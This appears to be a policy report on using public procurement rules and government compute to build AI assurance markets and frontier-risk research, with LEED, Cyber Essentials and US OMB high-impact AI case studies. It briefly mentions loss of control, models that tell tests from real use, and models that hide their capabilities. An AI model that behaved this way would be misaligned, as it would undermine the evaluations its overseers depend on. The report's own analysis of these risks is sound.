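# How governments can use purchasing rules and computing resources to support AI assurance and safety research

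## AI assurance, frontier risks and two ways governments can support work on them

Governments buy a great deal of software, and a growing share of it uses artificial intelligence to flag suspicious benefit claims, sort applications or answer questions from the public. They also own or fund many of the large computers that university scientists use. This gives them some influence over AI safety, even where they do not regulate AI companies directly. A public body can decline to buy a system until the supplier provides evidence that it works safely, which creates paying customers for those who produce such evidence. A government can also give researchers time on its computers to study the dangers of the most capable AI models.

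Governments can require evidence through procurement, the process by which a public body decides what it needs, invites offers, chooses a supplier and signs a contract. They can also support research through compute, the processing power that developers and researchers use to train, run and study AI models.

### What AI assurance consists of

The word "assurance" comes from accountancy. The UK government's *Introduction to AI assurance* (2024) defines AI assurance as measuring, evaluating and communicating the trustworthiness of AI systems. Measuring means gathering data on how a system behaves. Evaluating means judging those data against a criterion such as a technical standard or a legal duty. Communicating means presenting the results in a form that a buyer, a regulator or the public can use, so a supplier that tests its product but doesn't share the results has completed only part of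 the assurance process.

After the 2008 financial crisis, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency hired private vendors to build MiDAS, an automated system that checked eligibility and flagged likely fraud. Carr (2024) describes the results in *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*. Between 2013 and 2015 the agency, acting on the system's output, wrongly accused about 40,000 people and stripped them of benefits. The error rate reached 93%. When lawyers asked for the evidence behind the accusations, neither the agency nor the state had any. In January 2024 a court approved a $20 million settlement for about 3,000 of the accused. MiDAS predates modern language models, but an agency that buys a fraud-flagging system today still needs a way to check that the flags are right before anyone loses a payment.

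The agency, or someone it trusts, can start by running the system on old claims whose true outcomes caseworkers have already established, and counting the mistakes. The UK government's *Portfolio of AI assurance techniques* describes performance testing as assessment against predetermined quantitative requirements. Setting those requirements is hard because there are several reasonable ways to count mistakes. For example, Amsterdam built a model to pick out welfare applications that deserved investigation, and the investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports obtained the city's figures for its article *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*. The first version wrongly flagged 17.7% of all non-Dutch applicants and 13.7% of Dutch ones, which looks like bias against non-Dutch applicants. But among the people it flagged, it was wrong about 39.6% of the Dutch and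 33.3% of the non-Dutch, which looks like bias against Dutch applicants. Both calculations are correct. When groups differ in how often an investigation is warranted, narrowing one of these gaps tends to widen another, so a test result is of little use until the buyer has decided which error matters most.

An audit is a wider and more formal review. The auditor may examine the system's performance, whether the organisation around it follows its own procedures, or both. An audit of a fraud-flagging system would include whether a person checks each accusation before payments stop, and whether the file holds any evidence a claimant could contest. Who does the assurance work matters a good deal. Self-attestation is the supplier's own statement that it meets a requirement, while third-party assurance comes from an organisation that is neither the supplier nor the buyer.

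Certification is an assessor's declaration, after a successful assessment, that a product, process or firm meets a published standard. Later buyers can rely on the certificate without repeating the work, but they have to trust the assessor. Accreditation gives them grounds for that trust. As the UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) explains, an accreditation body (in Britain, UKAS) confirms that an assessor is competent and impartial enough to certify others.

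Assurance also includes monitoring a system after it goes into use, and Amsterdam's experience shows why this matters. After finding the bias against applicants with a migration background, the city changed the weights on its training data, and most of that bias disappeared in testing. But new biases appeared in a live pilot from June to August 2023. Women were 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch nationals were more likely to be wrongly flagged than non-Dutch ones. The city shelved the project that November. It had tested far more thoroughly than most (Rotterdam told Lighthouse Reports that it had never run a bias test on its own model), yet the tests did not predict what happened in use. In *An audit of 9 algorithms used by the Dutch government* (2022), the Netherlands Court of Audit recommended that ministries buying algorithms from outside suppliers document the agreed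 terms and keep checking compliance.

### Frontier models and frontier risks

General-purpose AI models, such as those behind chatbots and coding agents, can do many tasks, unlike a system that only flags fraud. The most capable of them at any given time are called frontier models. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines these as models whose performance is no more than a year behind the best available, so an unchanged model can stop being a frontier model as better ones are released.

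Frontier risks are the severe risks that come with frontier AI models: help with cyberattacks or with biological and chemical weapons, and loss of human control. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the work of more than 100 independent experts, describes loss of control as AI systems operating outside anyone's control with no clear path to regaining it. The evidence is stronger for some of these risks than for others. Criminals and state-linked attackers already use general-purpose AI in their operations. Several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because they could not rule out that the models would help novices build biological or chemical weapons. Later in 2026, *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) placed misuse and crime among the risks already most visible in both actual incidents and model capabilities.

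Suppose a benefits agency buys an assistant that runs on a frontier model. The agency can use its own cases and staff to check whether the assistant gives claimants correct advice, because that question concerns only one use of the model. Whether the same model could help someone break into a power company's network does not depend on how the agency uses it, and the victims may have no connection to the agency. Assessing this risk also means measuring the most that a determined person could get out of the model, rather than an average error rate. This is awkward to measure because, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes, some tests require prompting a model to take part in dangerous work, and models now more often distinguish a test from real use.

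Both kinds of risk can still be present in the same product. A fault in a widely used model can spread to every application built on it. Brundage and colleagues argue that an audit of a company building on a frontier model is fully credible only if someone has audited the model too.

### Why the market supplies too little of either

The trouble with assurance begins when buyers cannot tell good AI systems from bad ones. Economists call the result a market for lemons, after the American slang for a bad used car. If λ is the share of bad systems on sale, and a good system is worth u_H to the buyer and a bad one u_L, the buyer will pay at most the average value, (1 − λ)u_H + λu_L. If that is less than a good system costs to make, the makers of good systems leave the market. This raises λ, which lowers the price again.

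Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026), in *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market for Lemons?*, put 330 people into a simulated version of this market. Participants judged loan applications, skin images and hotel reviews. In each of 30 rounds, they could decide for themselves or delegate to one of ten AI systems, and a correct answer earned 30 coins. Good systems were right 90% of the time and bad ones, or lemons, 15%, so delegating earned an average of 27 coins a round with a good system and 4.5 with a lemon. The researchers expected unaided people to earn about 16.5. If six of the ten systems are lemons, picking blindly yields an average of 0.4 × 27 + 0.6 × 4.5 = 13.5 coins, so people would do better to decide for themselves. If a label showing measured accuracy exposes four of the lemons and misses two, four of the six systems that still look good are good. The expected return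 from picking among those six is 19.5 coins, so even this imperfect label makes delegating worthwhile.

Real participants behaved roughly as the arithmetic predicts. With the label they avoided lemons far more often, and the gain was large enough to offset a doubling in the number of lemons. They did not delegate more often overall. Even a separate group who saw everything about each system delegated only about 58% of their decisions, and so lost around 20% of their possible earnings. Better information therefore improved people's choices among systems without making them much more willing to use one. The experiment also held prices fixed and had no human sellers, so it did not test whether good suppliers leave the market. Its participants had only a few pence at stake on each choice, whereas a government tender involves specialists and months of work.

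Erlei and colleagues accept that voluntary disclosure could solve the lemons problem in theory, but point out that it often stalls in practice. If quality is checkable and disclosure is free, the best supplier will disclose, the second best will follow to avoid being grouped with the rest, and buyers will soon take silence as a sign of a bad product. The process stalls because sellers publish the flattering figures and withhold the others, and AI suppliers have plenty of benchmarks to choose from. Brundage and colleagues note that responsible developers bear the cost of safety work while less careful ones can make similar claims more cheaply. A supplier that pays for real proof therefore gets little in return unless buyers can recognise and prefer it.

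*Assuring a Responsible Future for AI* (2024), a study of the British AI assurance market by the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, found that demand was below its potential. The market was worth about £1 billion at the time. Most customers sought assurance to protect their reputation, and firms could not clearly tell from end consumers' purchases which risks to reduce. Members of the public in the study's focus groups did not trust assurance that came only from a profit-motivated developer.

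Research on frontier risks is underfunded for a different reason, which is that it can be a public good. One person can use a public good without leaving less for others, and its producer cannot easily exclude anyone from using it. A published method for detecting that a model is hiding what it can do is a good example, because rivals can use it for free and the firm that paid for it keeps only a fraction of the benefit. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025) considers how far the idea applies to AI, using climate change, nuclear safety and global health as comparisons. Not all safety work is a public good. Developers have good reason to pay for making a model more reliable, since that also makes it easier to sell. Their incentive is weakest where the harm falls on outsiders, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that a firm that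 delays a release for more testing risks losing customers to one that does not.

Universities might fill the gap, since they routinely publish research, but most academics lack the computing power. Allen and Taufer (2026), in *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?*, cite a 2024 survey in which a typical academic AI researcher could use about four GPUs (the chips that do most AI computation) at a time. About 85% had no budget for renting more. Consistent with this, *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact* (2026) found that only 11.7% of language AI papers that reported a GPU count used nine or more in 2025, and that papers with industry participation reported more capacity.

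How much this holds research back is less certain. Some good questions need little hardware. Researchers also choose questions to suit the hardware they have, so the papers cannot show what went unstudied. *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (2025) found only a modest correlation between the number of GPUs and citations, and a stronger one between total processing speed and citations. Researchers are also short of model access, which ranges from permission to send a model questions to the ability to inspect its internal weights. Leading companies hold systems more capable than any they let outsiders use.

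### From a contract or an allocation to a safer system

The case for using procurement rests on a chain of four steps:

1. A public body states in its tender that suppliers of a high-stakes system, one whose use can seriously affect people's rights, safety or access to services, must show specified evidence of safety.
2. Suppliers that want the contract produce the evidence, for instance test results, an audit report and a plan for monitoring.
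3. Where the buyer will not take the supplier's word, suppliers pay independent assessors, who can then afford to hire, specialise and improve their methods.
4. Assessors find faults and suppliers fix them. Since suppliers often sell much the same product to many customers, better practice reaches buyers who never asked for it.

If a tender accepts self-attestation, the chain stops after step 2 because no assessor is paid. There is some direct evidence for step 4. Brundage and colleagues report that pre-release testing by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (then CAISI, now CAISSI) found safety problems that developers then addressed. However, both testers were public bodies, and no purchase depended on the results.

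The case for public compute runs as follows:

1. A government allots GPU-hours (one GPU running for one hour) to researchers who study frontier risks, through a programme such as the UK's AI Research Resource (AIRR) or the US National AI Research Resource (NAIRR).
2. The researchers run experiments too large for their own machines, such as retraining a big model many times to see whether a safeguard survives.
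3. They publish what they learn as a method that others can use: a test, a safeguard or a way of monitoring.
4. Developers and assessors adopt the method, and systems become safer.

The government controls only the first step here. The two chains of steps can also connect, since a published test may become part of the evidence a public buyer requires.

A purchasing requirement reaches only firms that want the government contract, while regulation can bind every firm in a market. Brundage and colleagues call procurement a potential middle ground between industry-wide mandates and inaction, but caution that some frontier developers sell nothing to government. Governments can also support research by allocating compute, which is scarce but helps only groups that already have the staff and model access to use it. With a cash grant, a group can buy whatever it lacks, including people's time.

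## How a purchasing requirement creates demand, and what earlier mandates achieved

### When a supplier pays for an assessment

A supplier will pay for an assessment if it expects to earn more from the public contracts that the assessment opens up than the assessment costs. Let C be the full cost of the evidence, including any repairs the assessor insists on. Let n be the number of covered tenders the supplier expects to enter while the evidence stays valid, p its chance of winning each one, and m its profit on each contract it wins. The supplier pays if

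n × p × m > C.

For example, a supplier that makes £100,000 on each contract it wins, and wins one tender in five, earns an average of £20,000 per tender. A £150,000 assessment therefore pays for itself only if the supplier expects to enter at least eight tenders before the evidence expires. A small firm that expects to enter two will not bid, and the public buyer will have fewer offers.

Suppose instead that assurance earns extra points when the buyer scores the bids, and that those points raise the supplier's chance of winning from 20% to 25%. The assessment then adds only £5,000 to the value of each tender, and the supplier would have to enter more than 30 to recover the cost. A strict requirement therefore creates much more demand than a preference, but it also drives away more small firms.

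The UK government's *PPN 014 Cyber essentials scheme* (2025), the current rule on cybersecurity certificates for public suppliers, requires a firm to have its certificate before the contract is awarded, not when it bids. The firm can therefore wait to see whether it is likely to win before paying for certification. This works for a certificate that costs a small company £300 to £500 and involves a questionnaire. It would work less well for an AI assessment that takes months, because the buyer would have to delay the contract until the assessor finished.

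Assessors' income depends on how often buyers accept assessments that someone else has already commissioned. Suppose public bodies make 1,000 covered purchases in a year, but many buy the same products, so only 200 distinct systems are involved. Each assessment costs £150,000.

| What buyers accept | Assessors' revenue | Average cost per purchase |
|---|---|---|
| Only a fresh assessment for every purchase | £150 million | £150,000 |
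| One assessment per system, which all buyers reuse | £30 million | £30,000 |
| One assessment per system, plus a £20,000 local check for every purchase | £50 million | £50,000 |

Reusing assessments cuts suppliers' assessment costs by four-fifths and reduces assessors' revenue by the same amount. A government that wants cheap bids would therefore allow reuse, while one that wants a large assurance industry would not. Britain's AI assurance market was worth £1 billion in 2024, so the requirement would have added 3% (£30 million) with reuse or 15% (£150 million) without it.

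The larger figure isn't obviously better. If five assessors run the same tests on the same product, the fifth will probably find little that the first four missed, and suppliers will build the cost into their prices, so the public pays for the repetition. But in a very small market, assessors may not have enough work to justify building test tools and training specialists. The third arrangement in the table is a compromise that funds repeated work only where it is likely to find something new, in the buyer's own data and procedures. A shared product assessment would probably have missed the new biases that Amsterdam's welfare model developed once the city tried it on live cases. FedRAMP, the US government's security authorisation scheme for cloud services, also relies on agencies reusing one another's assessments.

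### When the effect reaches private customers

A purchasing rule applies only to what the government buys. Private customers benefit if the supplier sells them the same assured product, and whether it does so depends on what a second version would cost. *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (2022) analyzes when companies facing the same choice under EU regulation will sell the compliant product everywhere. Such a company has already paid the fixed costs of compliance in order to sell in Europe. If it sells one version worldwide, it also bears the variable costs of compliance for every customer elsewhere. If it keeps two versions, it saves those variable costs but has to develop and maintain two products. The earlier in development the versions diverge, the more work the company has to do twice.

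The same reasoning applies to a supplier with public and private customers. Suppose a supplier has 50 private customers, and maintaining a separate unassured version for them would cost £250,000 a year. If the public requirement adds £2,000 of monitoring per customer, extending it to all 50 costs £100,000, and the supplier will sell everyone the assured version. If the requirement is a £10,000 bias test on each customer's own data, extending it costs £500,000, and private customers will get the test only if they ask and pay for it. So improvements to the product itself, such as a fix for a security flaw, should spread easily to private customers, while work that the supplier has to repeat for each customer should spread much less. The effect is also weaker where a supplier already keeps a separate government version for other reasons, because it is already paying for the separation.

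Private buyers can also copy the rule. A bank that does not know what to require of an AI supplier may adopt the government's requirements, and a firm that had to obtain a certificate may ask its own suppliers for the same one.

*Government Green Procurement Spillovers* (Simcoe and Toffel, 2014) also describes several ways a mandate can backfire. If qualified suppliers are scarce and their number can't grow quickly, government purchases push up the price and crowd out private buyers. In AI assurance, a sudden public requirement could leave a hospital group that used to commission voluntary audits unable to find an auditor. A sharp pass mark can also lead suppliers that would have done more to do just enough to pass. And private customers may feel that the public sector is already dealing with the problem. Which of these effects dominates is an empirical question, and there is better evidence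 on it from buildings than from software.

### Green building rules in California

LEED (Leadership in Energy and Environmental Design) is a certification scheme for buildings that the nonprofit US Green Building Council started in 1998. A developer registers a project, earns points for features such as efficient heating or bicycle racks, and receives a certificate once the building is finished. Architects, engineers and contractors can pass an exam to become LEED Accredited Professionals. In the 2000s, some American cities began to require green certification for new municipal buildings, but did not require it of private developers. About 90% of these purchasing rules named LEED as the standard.

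Simcoe and Toffel tested whether a public purchasing rule changes private behaviour, using data on 735 Californian cities from 2001 to 2008. The cities that adopted a rule were already larger, richer, better educated and greener, so a simple comparison would have been misleading. Simcoe and Toffel therefore grouped cities by population and by the share of cars that were Toyota Priuses, which they used as a measure of green tastes. They dropped any group that did not contain both adopters and non-adopters, then weighted the remaining cities so that adopters and non-adopters matched. This left 26 adopters and 180 controls, which were also similar in income, education and solar installations, although these were not used in the matching. California's four largest cities were excluded because there were no comparable cities.

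Each year that a rule had been in force was associated with 2.1 more private LEED registrations in the city, which the researchers describe as a 30% increase relative to the average of 7.4 registrations per city over the whole period. Municipal registrations rose by 0.56 a year, so the private response was nearly four times as large as the government's own additional demand. The number of accredited professionals rose by 9.2 a year, or 22%, although that estimate is statistically significant only at the 10% level.

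In 80 cities that had no rule but bordered one that did, private registrations also rose by 12% and accreditations by about 10% relative to matched controls. These smaller effects help separate the rule's influence from that of other policies, because a city council that likes green buildings might also speed up permits for them, but it can't do so in a neighboring city.

The evidence for change over time is weaker. When Simcoe and Toffel compared the same cities before and after adoption, the estimates for the adopters were positive but not statistically significant. The estimates for neighbouring cities were significant, but professionals there had already been taking the exam at a faster rate before the rules took effect. The researchers suggest that public debate ahead of a vote might explain this, but it might also reflect regional enthusiasm for green building that would have grown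 without any rule.

The researchers also wanted to know how the effect worked. They suspected that developers would not build green until they could find architects who knew how, and that architects would not learn until developers asked. If so, more architects should lead to more registrations, and more registrations to more architects. To separate the two directions, the researchers used instrumental variables, which are outside influences that affect one factor directly and the other only through the first.

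To estimate how professionals affect developers, the researchers looked at rules in cities 25 to 50 miles away. Such a rule gives architects across the region a reason to take the exam, but it gives a local developer no direct reason to certify a building. Where distant rules had raised the number of nearby professionals by a factor of about 2.7 (one unit on a logarithmic scale), a city had 0.56 more private registrations. To estimate how developers affect professionals, the researchers used the amount of new construction in a city, holding population constant, and found that each private registration led to about three more accredited professionals. Both effects were positive, as the chicken-and-egg account requires. The first estimate depends on distant rules having no other connection to local developers, which is hard to guarantee in a state where environmental politics spread quickly.

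The evidence fits two other explanations less well. The rules did not have more effect in greener cities, as they should have if they worked by making people aware of LEED. The effect was also no smaller in large cities, where competition was already strong, as it should have been if the rules worked by lowering existing suppliers' prices. This suggests that the rules mainly gave architects and contractors enough confidence in future demand to invest in a skill, which is close to what advocates of AI assurance requirements hope for.

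Simcoe and Toffel warn against applying their result where the government buys only a small share of the product or where certification brings few direct benefits. In construction, public bodies accounted for 26% of spending on maintenance and repair, and LEED buildings had rents 3% to 5% higher. The study counted certificates and did not measure energy use, so it is evidence that purchasing rules spread a standard, but it does not show how much good the standard did.

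### Cyber Essentials in the United Kingdom

Cyber Essentials is closer to AI assurance, since it deals with digital risks and the UK government created it partly for use in procurement. It certifies that an organisation has five basic protections against common internet attacks: firewalls, secure configuration, control over user accounts, malware protection, and prompt security updates. At the basic level, the applicant fills in a questionnaire and an independent certification body checks the answers. Cyber Essentials Plus adds technical tests of the applicant's systems. The UK government's *Procurement Policy Note 09/14* (2014) made the scheme mandatory for certain central government contracts advertised after 1 October 2014. The current rule covers contracts in which suppliers handle citizens' or officials' personal information or provide certain computer systems, and lets suppliers show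 that they have equivalent controls instead.

The requirement brought in customers for certification. Pye Tait Consulting's *Cyber Essentials Scheme Impact Evaluation* (2024), which the government commissioned, surveyed 606 current and former certificate holders. The most common main reason for first getting certified was a contractual requirement, given by 35%. The evaluation's summary attributes this to government contracts, although the survey answer did not specify whose contract it was. Another 17% said that a customer had required it, and 16% named improving their own security. Monthly certifications rose from 500 in January 2017 to more than 3,500 in February 2024.

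The scheme also created a small certification industry. According to *Cyber Essentials*, a brochure from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, 380 certification bodies employed 927 assessors and issued 37,298 basic certificates in the year to March 2025. At £300 to £500 each, those certificates would bring in roughly £11 million to £19 million, or an average of £30,000 to £50,000 per certification body. These are rough minimums, because larger organisations pay more and the estimate excludes the 11,950 Plus certificates. Even so, most of these firms must earn much of their income from other work. The low price makes the certificate affordable to a two-person supplier but also keeps the certification market small, which is the tension in the worked example above.

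The rule has spread to private supply chains, but slowly. Of the certificate holders that Pye Tait Consulting surveyed, 15% required Cyber Essentials of their own suppliers and planned to continue, 33% were actively considering it, and 51% were doing neither. Informal preference was more common, with 61% saying they were more likely to choose a certified supplier, as did 23% of organisations that had never held a certificate. Some large firms have gone further, such as St James's Place, a pensions and life insurance company, which asked the more than 2,800 independent businesses in its network to obtain Cyber Essentials Plus. The May 2026 newsletter of the UK's science and technology department (DSIT, 2026) described a voluntary Cyber Resilience Pledge whose signatories will require Cyber Essentials across their supply chains. The government needed this pledge twelve years after its own mandate,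 which suggests that private buyers are slow to copy public rules.

Take-up across the whole economy is still low. *Trickle-down cyber economics*, a news report by The Record on the scheme's tenth anniversary, put it at about 31,000 of more than 5 million eligible organisations, or less than 1%. That comparison is a little unfair, since most British businesses have no employees. CyberSmart's *cyber essentials statistics*, compiled by a company that sells certification, counted 46,245 certificates in the year to June 2026, equal to 3.26% of businesses with employees. Larger firms are much more likely to be certified. In 2023 about 31% of large firms held a certificate, compared with 3.8% of those with 10 to 49 staff and 0.2% of those with fewer than 10. Most small firms never bid for a contract covered by the rule, so it doesn't apply to them.

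To show that the certificates made organisations safer, ministers most often quote a figure from insurance. According to the NCSC, organisations with the five controls make 92% fewer cyber insurance claims than those without them. The UK government used the same figure in a 2026 press release as proof that the scheme works.

A lower rate of insurance claims among certified organisations doesn't prove that certification works, because organisations choose whether to get certified, and those that do may differ from the rest in ways that affect their claims. Suppose that certification has no effect, and that careful firms make a claim in 2% of years and careless firms in 10%. If 90% of certified firms are careful, but only 20% of uncertified firms are, then 2.8% of certified firms and 8.4% of uncertified firms will claim each year. Certified firms would still make 67% fewer claims.

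There is some evidence of this kind of selection. Certificate holders in the government's survey thought it highly likely they would have introduced the controls without the scheme. In a separate official survey that Pye Tait Consulting cite, 59% of businesses using Cyber Essentials had given their boards cybersecurity training or an awareness session, compared with 15% of other businesses. Certification could explain part of that gap, but probably not all of it. An older version of the insurance figure, 80% fewer claims in 2022, comes from comparing organisations that held the same policy. That rules out differences in cover, but the certified organisations may still have been more careful about security to begin with.

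However, selection would have to be extreme to account for the whole 92%. In the example above, the gap could not exceed 80% even if every certified firm were careful and every uncertified one careless. A 2015 evaluation by Such and colleagues also found that the controls mitigated 99% of the internet-based weaknesses it examined. The certificate probably does have a protective effect, but one smaller than 92%. Selection is less of a concern at St James's Place, whose partners did not volunteer. The company reports a fall of around 80% in security incidents, but it has no comparison group. A better test would be to offer free certification by lottery, perhaps through a programme like the one that has already given free support to 554 small organisations, and compare winners with losers.

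Two limits of the scheme matter especially for AI. First, the certificate covers an organisation and not the products it sells, as PPN 014 makes clear, so a supplier with excellent firewalls can still sell a fraud detector that accuses the wrong people. Second, the basic certificate depends on the applicant's own answers, and only 1.1% of applicants fail. That could mean firms fix their problems before applying, or that the check is easy to pass. Some users told Pye Tait Consulting that it was a "tick-box" exercise for winning contracts.

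### Public contracts and company research

LEED and Cyber Essentials required suppliers to adopt practices that experts already understood. AI assurance also needs new methods, so it matters whether the prospect of public contracts leads companies to do research as well as comply. Belenzon and Cioaca studied this in *Guaranteed Markets and Corporate Scientific Research* (2021), using data on 4,520 listed American firms and $5.9 trillion of federal contracts from 1980 to 2015.

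When a US agency pays a company to develop something new, it often buys the finished product from that company without holding another competition, which creates "guaranteed demand". Production contracts average $93 million a year per contractor, compared with $18 million for research contracts. A company may therefore put its own money into the research stage to improve its chances of winning the production contract. In 2021, after NASA had chosen only SpaceX to continue developing a lunar lander, Blue Origin offered to cover up to $2 billion of contract costs to stay in the competition.

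Firms that win research contracts may have been about to do more research anyway. To isolate the effect of the contracts, Belenzon and Cioaca used changes in contracts that had little to do with any one company, such as unexpected increases in an agency's budget and the shift in federal spending at the end of the Cold War. They estimated that an extra $10 million of research contracts led a company to spend an extra $4.7 million of its own money on research and development, publish 3% more scientific papers and employ 10% more renowned scientists. They found no effect on patents, which suggests that the money went into early-stage science. The effect weakened over the decades as agencies moved towards commercially available products and held more open competitions for production contracts.

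This is only partly encouraging for AI assurance. The extra research was of the kind that companies usually underfund because rivals can use the results, but the incentive was unusually strong. A winner could expect a large contract with no competitor, whereas a supplier that meets an assurance requirement gains only the right to compete. The published version of the study, *Guaranteed Demand and Corporate R&D* (Belenzon and Cioaca, 2025), also found that the effect was concentrated in large companies that do both research and production. Independent assessors are almost by definition not companies of this kind, because their value lies in not making the product they assess. A government that wants assessors to develop new tests may have to pay for that research directly.

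An older result that Belenzon and Cioaca summarise is perhaps more relevant. Using data on US states from 1999 to 2009, Slavtchev and Wiederhold estimated that each dollar of procurement shifted from low-tech to high-tech industries led to 21 cents of additional private research spending. An assurance requirement likewise changes what the government buys without necessarily increasing how much it buys, although a shift between whole industries is a much bigger change than a new clause in a tender.

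### What AI assurance lacks

Brundage and colleagues recommend that governments make audits of frontier AI developers part of procurement, with the strongest requirements in fields such as health and defence. *Open Veins of Algorithmic Auditing* (2026) argues that requiring independent evaluations and incident reporting in each major acquisition would build local evaluation capacity in the Global South, and would survive changes of government better than standalone AI laws. Both proposals depend on purchasing rules creating demand for AI evaluation roughly as they did for LEED certification, but several of the conditions that helped LEED and Cyber Essentials are weaker or missing in AI.

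One difference between earlier mandates and a mandate for AI is how much the sellers depend on the government as a buyer. *Requiring Agencies To Purchase Energy Efficient Computer Equipment* (1993), President Clinton's order to US agencies, describes the federal government as the largest purchaser of computer equipment in the world. Governments have no such position with frontier AI developers, some of which sell them nothing.

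Another is a product that changes slowly enough for its assessment to stay valid. A building changes little after its inspection. Computer systems change faster, and PPN 014 warns that a firm that neglects its updates can fall out of compliance well before its annual renewal. An AI supplier may replace the underlying model several times in a year, and each replacement could invalidate part of the evidence. This reduces n, the number of tenders that one assessment can serve in the supplier's calculation, so a requirement costs more to meet.

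A shortage of assessors can also limit what a purchasing requirement achieves. Becoming a LEED Accredited Professional took some weeks of part-time study and an exam that cost about $350 in 2004, so the profession could grow quickly when demand appeared. Learning to judge whether a medical AI system is safe takes much longer. If a country has no accreditation body, the money spent on assessment may go abroad. *Open Veins of Algorithmic Auditing* calls for regional bodies so that the new market does not simply import certifiers from the Global North.

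The most serious gap is the lack of a settled standard. The Californian rules worked in part because nearly all of them named LEED, so an architect in one city knew the same qualification would be useful in the next. Cyber Essentials began with investigations of real attacks on several large organisations, which showed that one or more of five controls would have stopped each attack from progressing. Its designers considered many others but kept to those five, partly because each addition would have made certification harder and more expensive.

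Nobody has yet produced a comparably short and well-founded list for AI systems. Kim and Lai (2026), in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, offer a framework with interview questions for each group involved with a system, a scale for rating the system's adherence to good practice, and a report template adapted from accounting. They describe it as a prototype, with early evidence that it is usable and finds real problems. Assessors deciding today whether to train staff in this method or a rival face much the same uncertainty as Californian architects did before LEED became dominant.

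A government could end the uncertainty by naming a standard, as the Californian cities did, and Simcoe and Toffel's results suggest that investment would follow. But they also warn of lock-in, particularly if the standard comes from companies hoping to avoid stricter regulation. A poor AI standard would be hard to replace once hundreds of assessors had trained in it. Accepting equivalent evidence, as the UK does for Cyber Essentials, would leave room for better methods. UK buyers can judge equivalence because Cyber Essentials has five specific controls to compare with. For example, they can see that ISO 27001, a widely used international standard for information security, does not usually cover all five. A public body buying an AI system has no such reference point, so it would have to decide for itself, for each tender, whether two quite different reports provide the same assurance.

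## Deciding which AI purchases need assurance

A public body that demanded safety evidence for every product containing AI would spend much of its time on low-risk tools such as spelling checkers and map software. Any assurance scheme therefore starts by sorting purchases, and the sorting rule limits how many systems the later requirements can cover. The United States, the European Union and Canada all sort mainly by use, meaning what the system will do and whom it could harm.

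### The American test for "high-impact" AI

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB) sets management policy for US federal agencies. Under OMB's *Memo 25-21* (2025), or M-25-21, AI is high-impact when its output "serves as a principal basis" for a decision or action with a legal, material, binding or significant effect. The effect must be on civil rights or privacy, access to critical government services or to things like housing, credit and jobs, health and safety, critical infrastructure, or strategic assets. An agency therefore has to judge how serious the decision is and how much it rests on the AI.

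OMB presumes that 15 kinds of use are high-impact when AI is a principal basis for the decision. These include diagnosing patients, identifying criminal suspects, deciding benefit claims and detecting benefit fraud. An official who thinks a listed use does not meet the definition must tell the agency's chief AI officer in writing, and the agency must publish a summary. OMB states that a use can be high-impact with or without human oversight, but adds in a footnote that AI can form part of a high-impact process without being a principal basis for the outcome.

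For a high-impact use, the agency must follow seven minimum practices:

- test the system before deployment
- complete an impact assessment covering its purpose, data, costs and effects on rights
- monitor it in use
- train the staff who operate it
- provide suitable human oversight
- give affected people a timely human review and a chance to appeal, where appropriate
- take feedback from users and the public

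An agency that cannot see inside a supplier's model may test it by querying it, or by giving the supplier test data and getting the results back. Someone at the agency who did not help develop the system must also review the impact assessment. Because this reviewer works at the agency, the agency can comply without paying an outside assessor. The high-impact label therefore creates work for agency staff but does not by itself create demand for third-party assurance.

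The chief AI officer can waive a practice if following it would increase overall risk or unacceptably impede critical operations. Small, short pilots, national security systems and the intelligence agencies are exempt. For all other uses, agencies had 365 days, until 3 April 2026, to comply or stop using the AI.

### What agencies reported in 2026

The government's 2025 inventory, which OMB released in April 2026, listed 3,611 uses of AI, according to Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026). Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) found that agencies had labelled 445 of these uses (12.3%) high-impact. The inventory lacked some of the required information about safeguards for more than 85% of the high-impact uses already in operation. Agencies may have tested those systems, but the missing information leaves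 outsiders unable to check.

The Department of Veterans Affairs classified 59% of its AI uses as high-impact. FedScoop's *Fewer than 1% of HHS's AI uses are 'high impact'* reports that the Department of Health and Human Services classified just two out of nearly 450 that way. One system that the health department did not classify as high-impact extracts details about the parents of children separated from their families at the border. The department had labelled it safety-impacting a year earlier, but now reasoned that the tool only pulls data from scanned notices, so its output is not a principal basis for any decision. A planned tool would do a "first cut" at scoring scholarship essays, and the department did not list it even as presumed high-impact.

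Around the April deadline, some agencies documented safeguards for their high-impact AI systems, while others reclassified systems. FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* reports that Veterans Affairs filled in the safeguard fields for all 90 of its deployed high-impact uses and withdrew four others from operation. The Department of Energy relabelled two Microsoft Copilot products at a national laboratory as not high-impact. The Department of Homeland Security updated its inventory only in July. FedScoop's *Homeland Security's updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026) reports that, among other changes, the department moved a licence plate reader back to "pilot" without giving a reason. Immigration officers had been using the reader since September 2025, and pilot status can exempt a system from the minimum practices.

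Some of these changes may well be correct, since an AI office assistant at a laboratory might not make any important decisions. Brookings matched more than 1,000 uses across the 2024 and 2025 inventories and found that 85% of those with the old risk labels were still classed as high-impact under the new one. Agencies downgraded 32, more than half of them on the "principal basis" ground, and upgraded eight. But FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* reports that agencies placed a further 110 uses in a new category, "presumed high-impact but determined not", often on the same ground.

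Agencies hardly ever used waivers, and the rules give them little reason to. An agency must report each waiver to OMB within 30 days, with evidence, and recertify it every year. If the agency instead finds that the use is not high-impact, it submits that finding to its own chief AI officer, and to OMB only on request. The finding also exempts the use from all seven practices, whereas a waiver covers only the ones it names.

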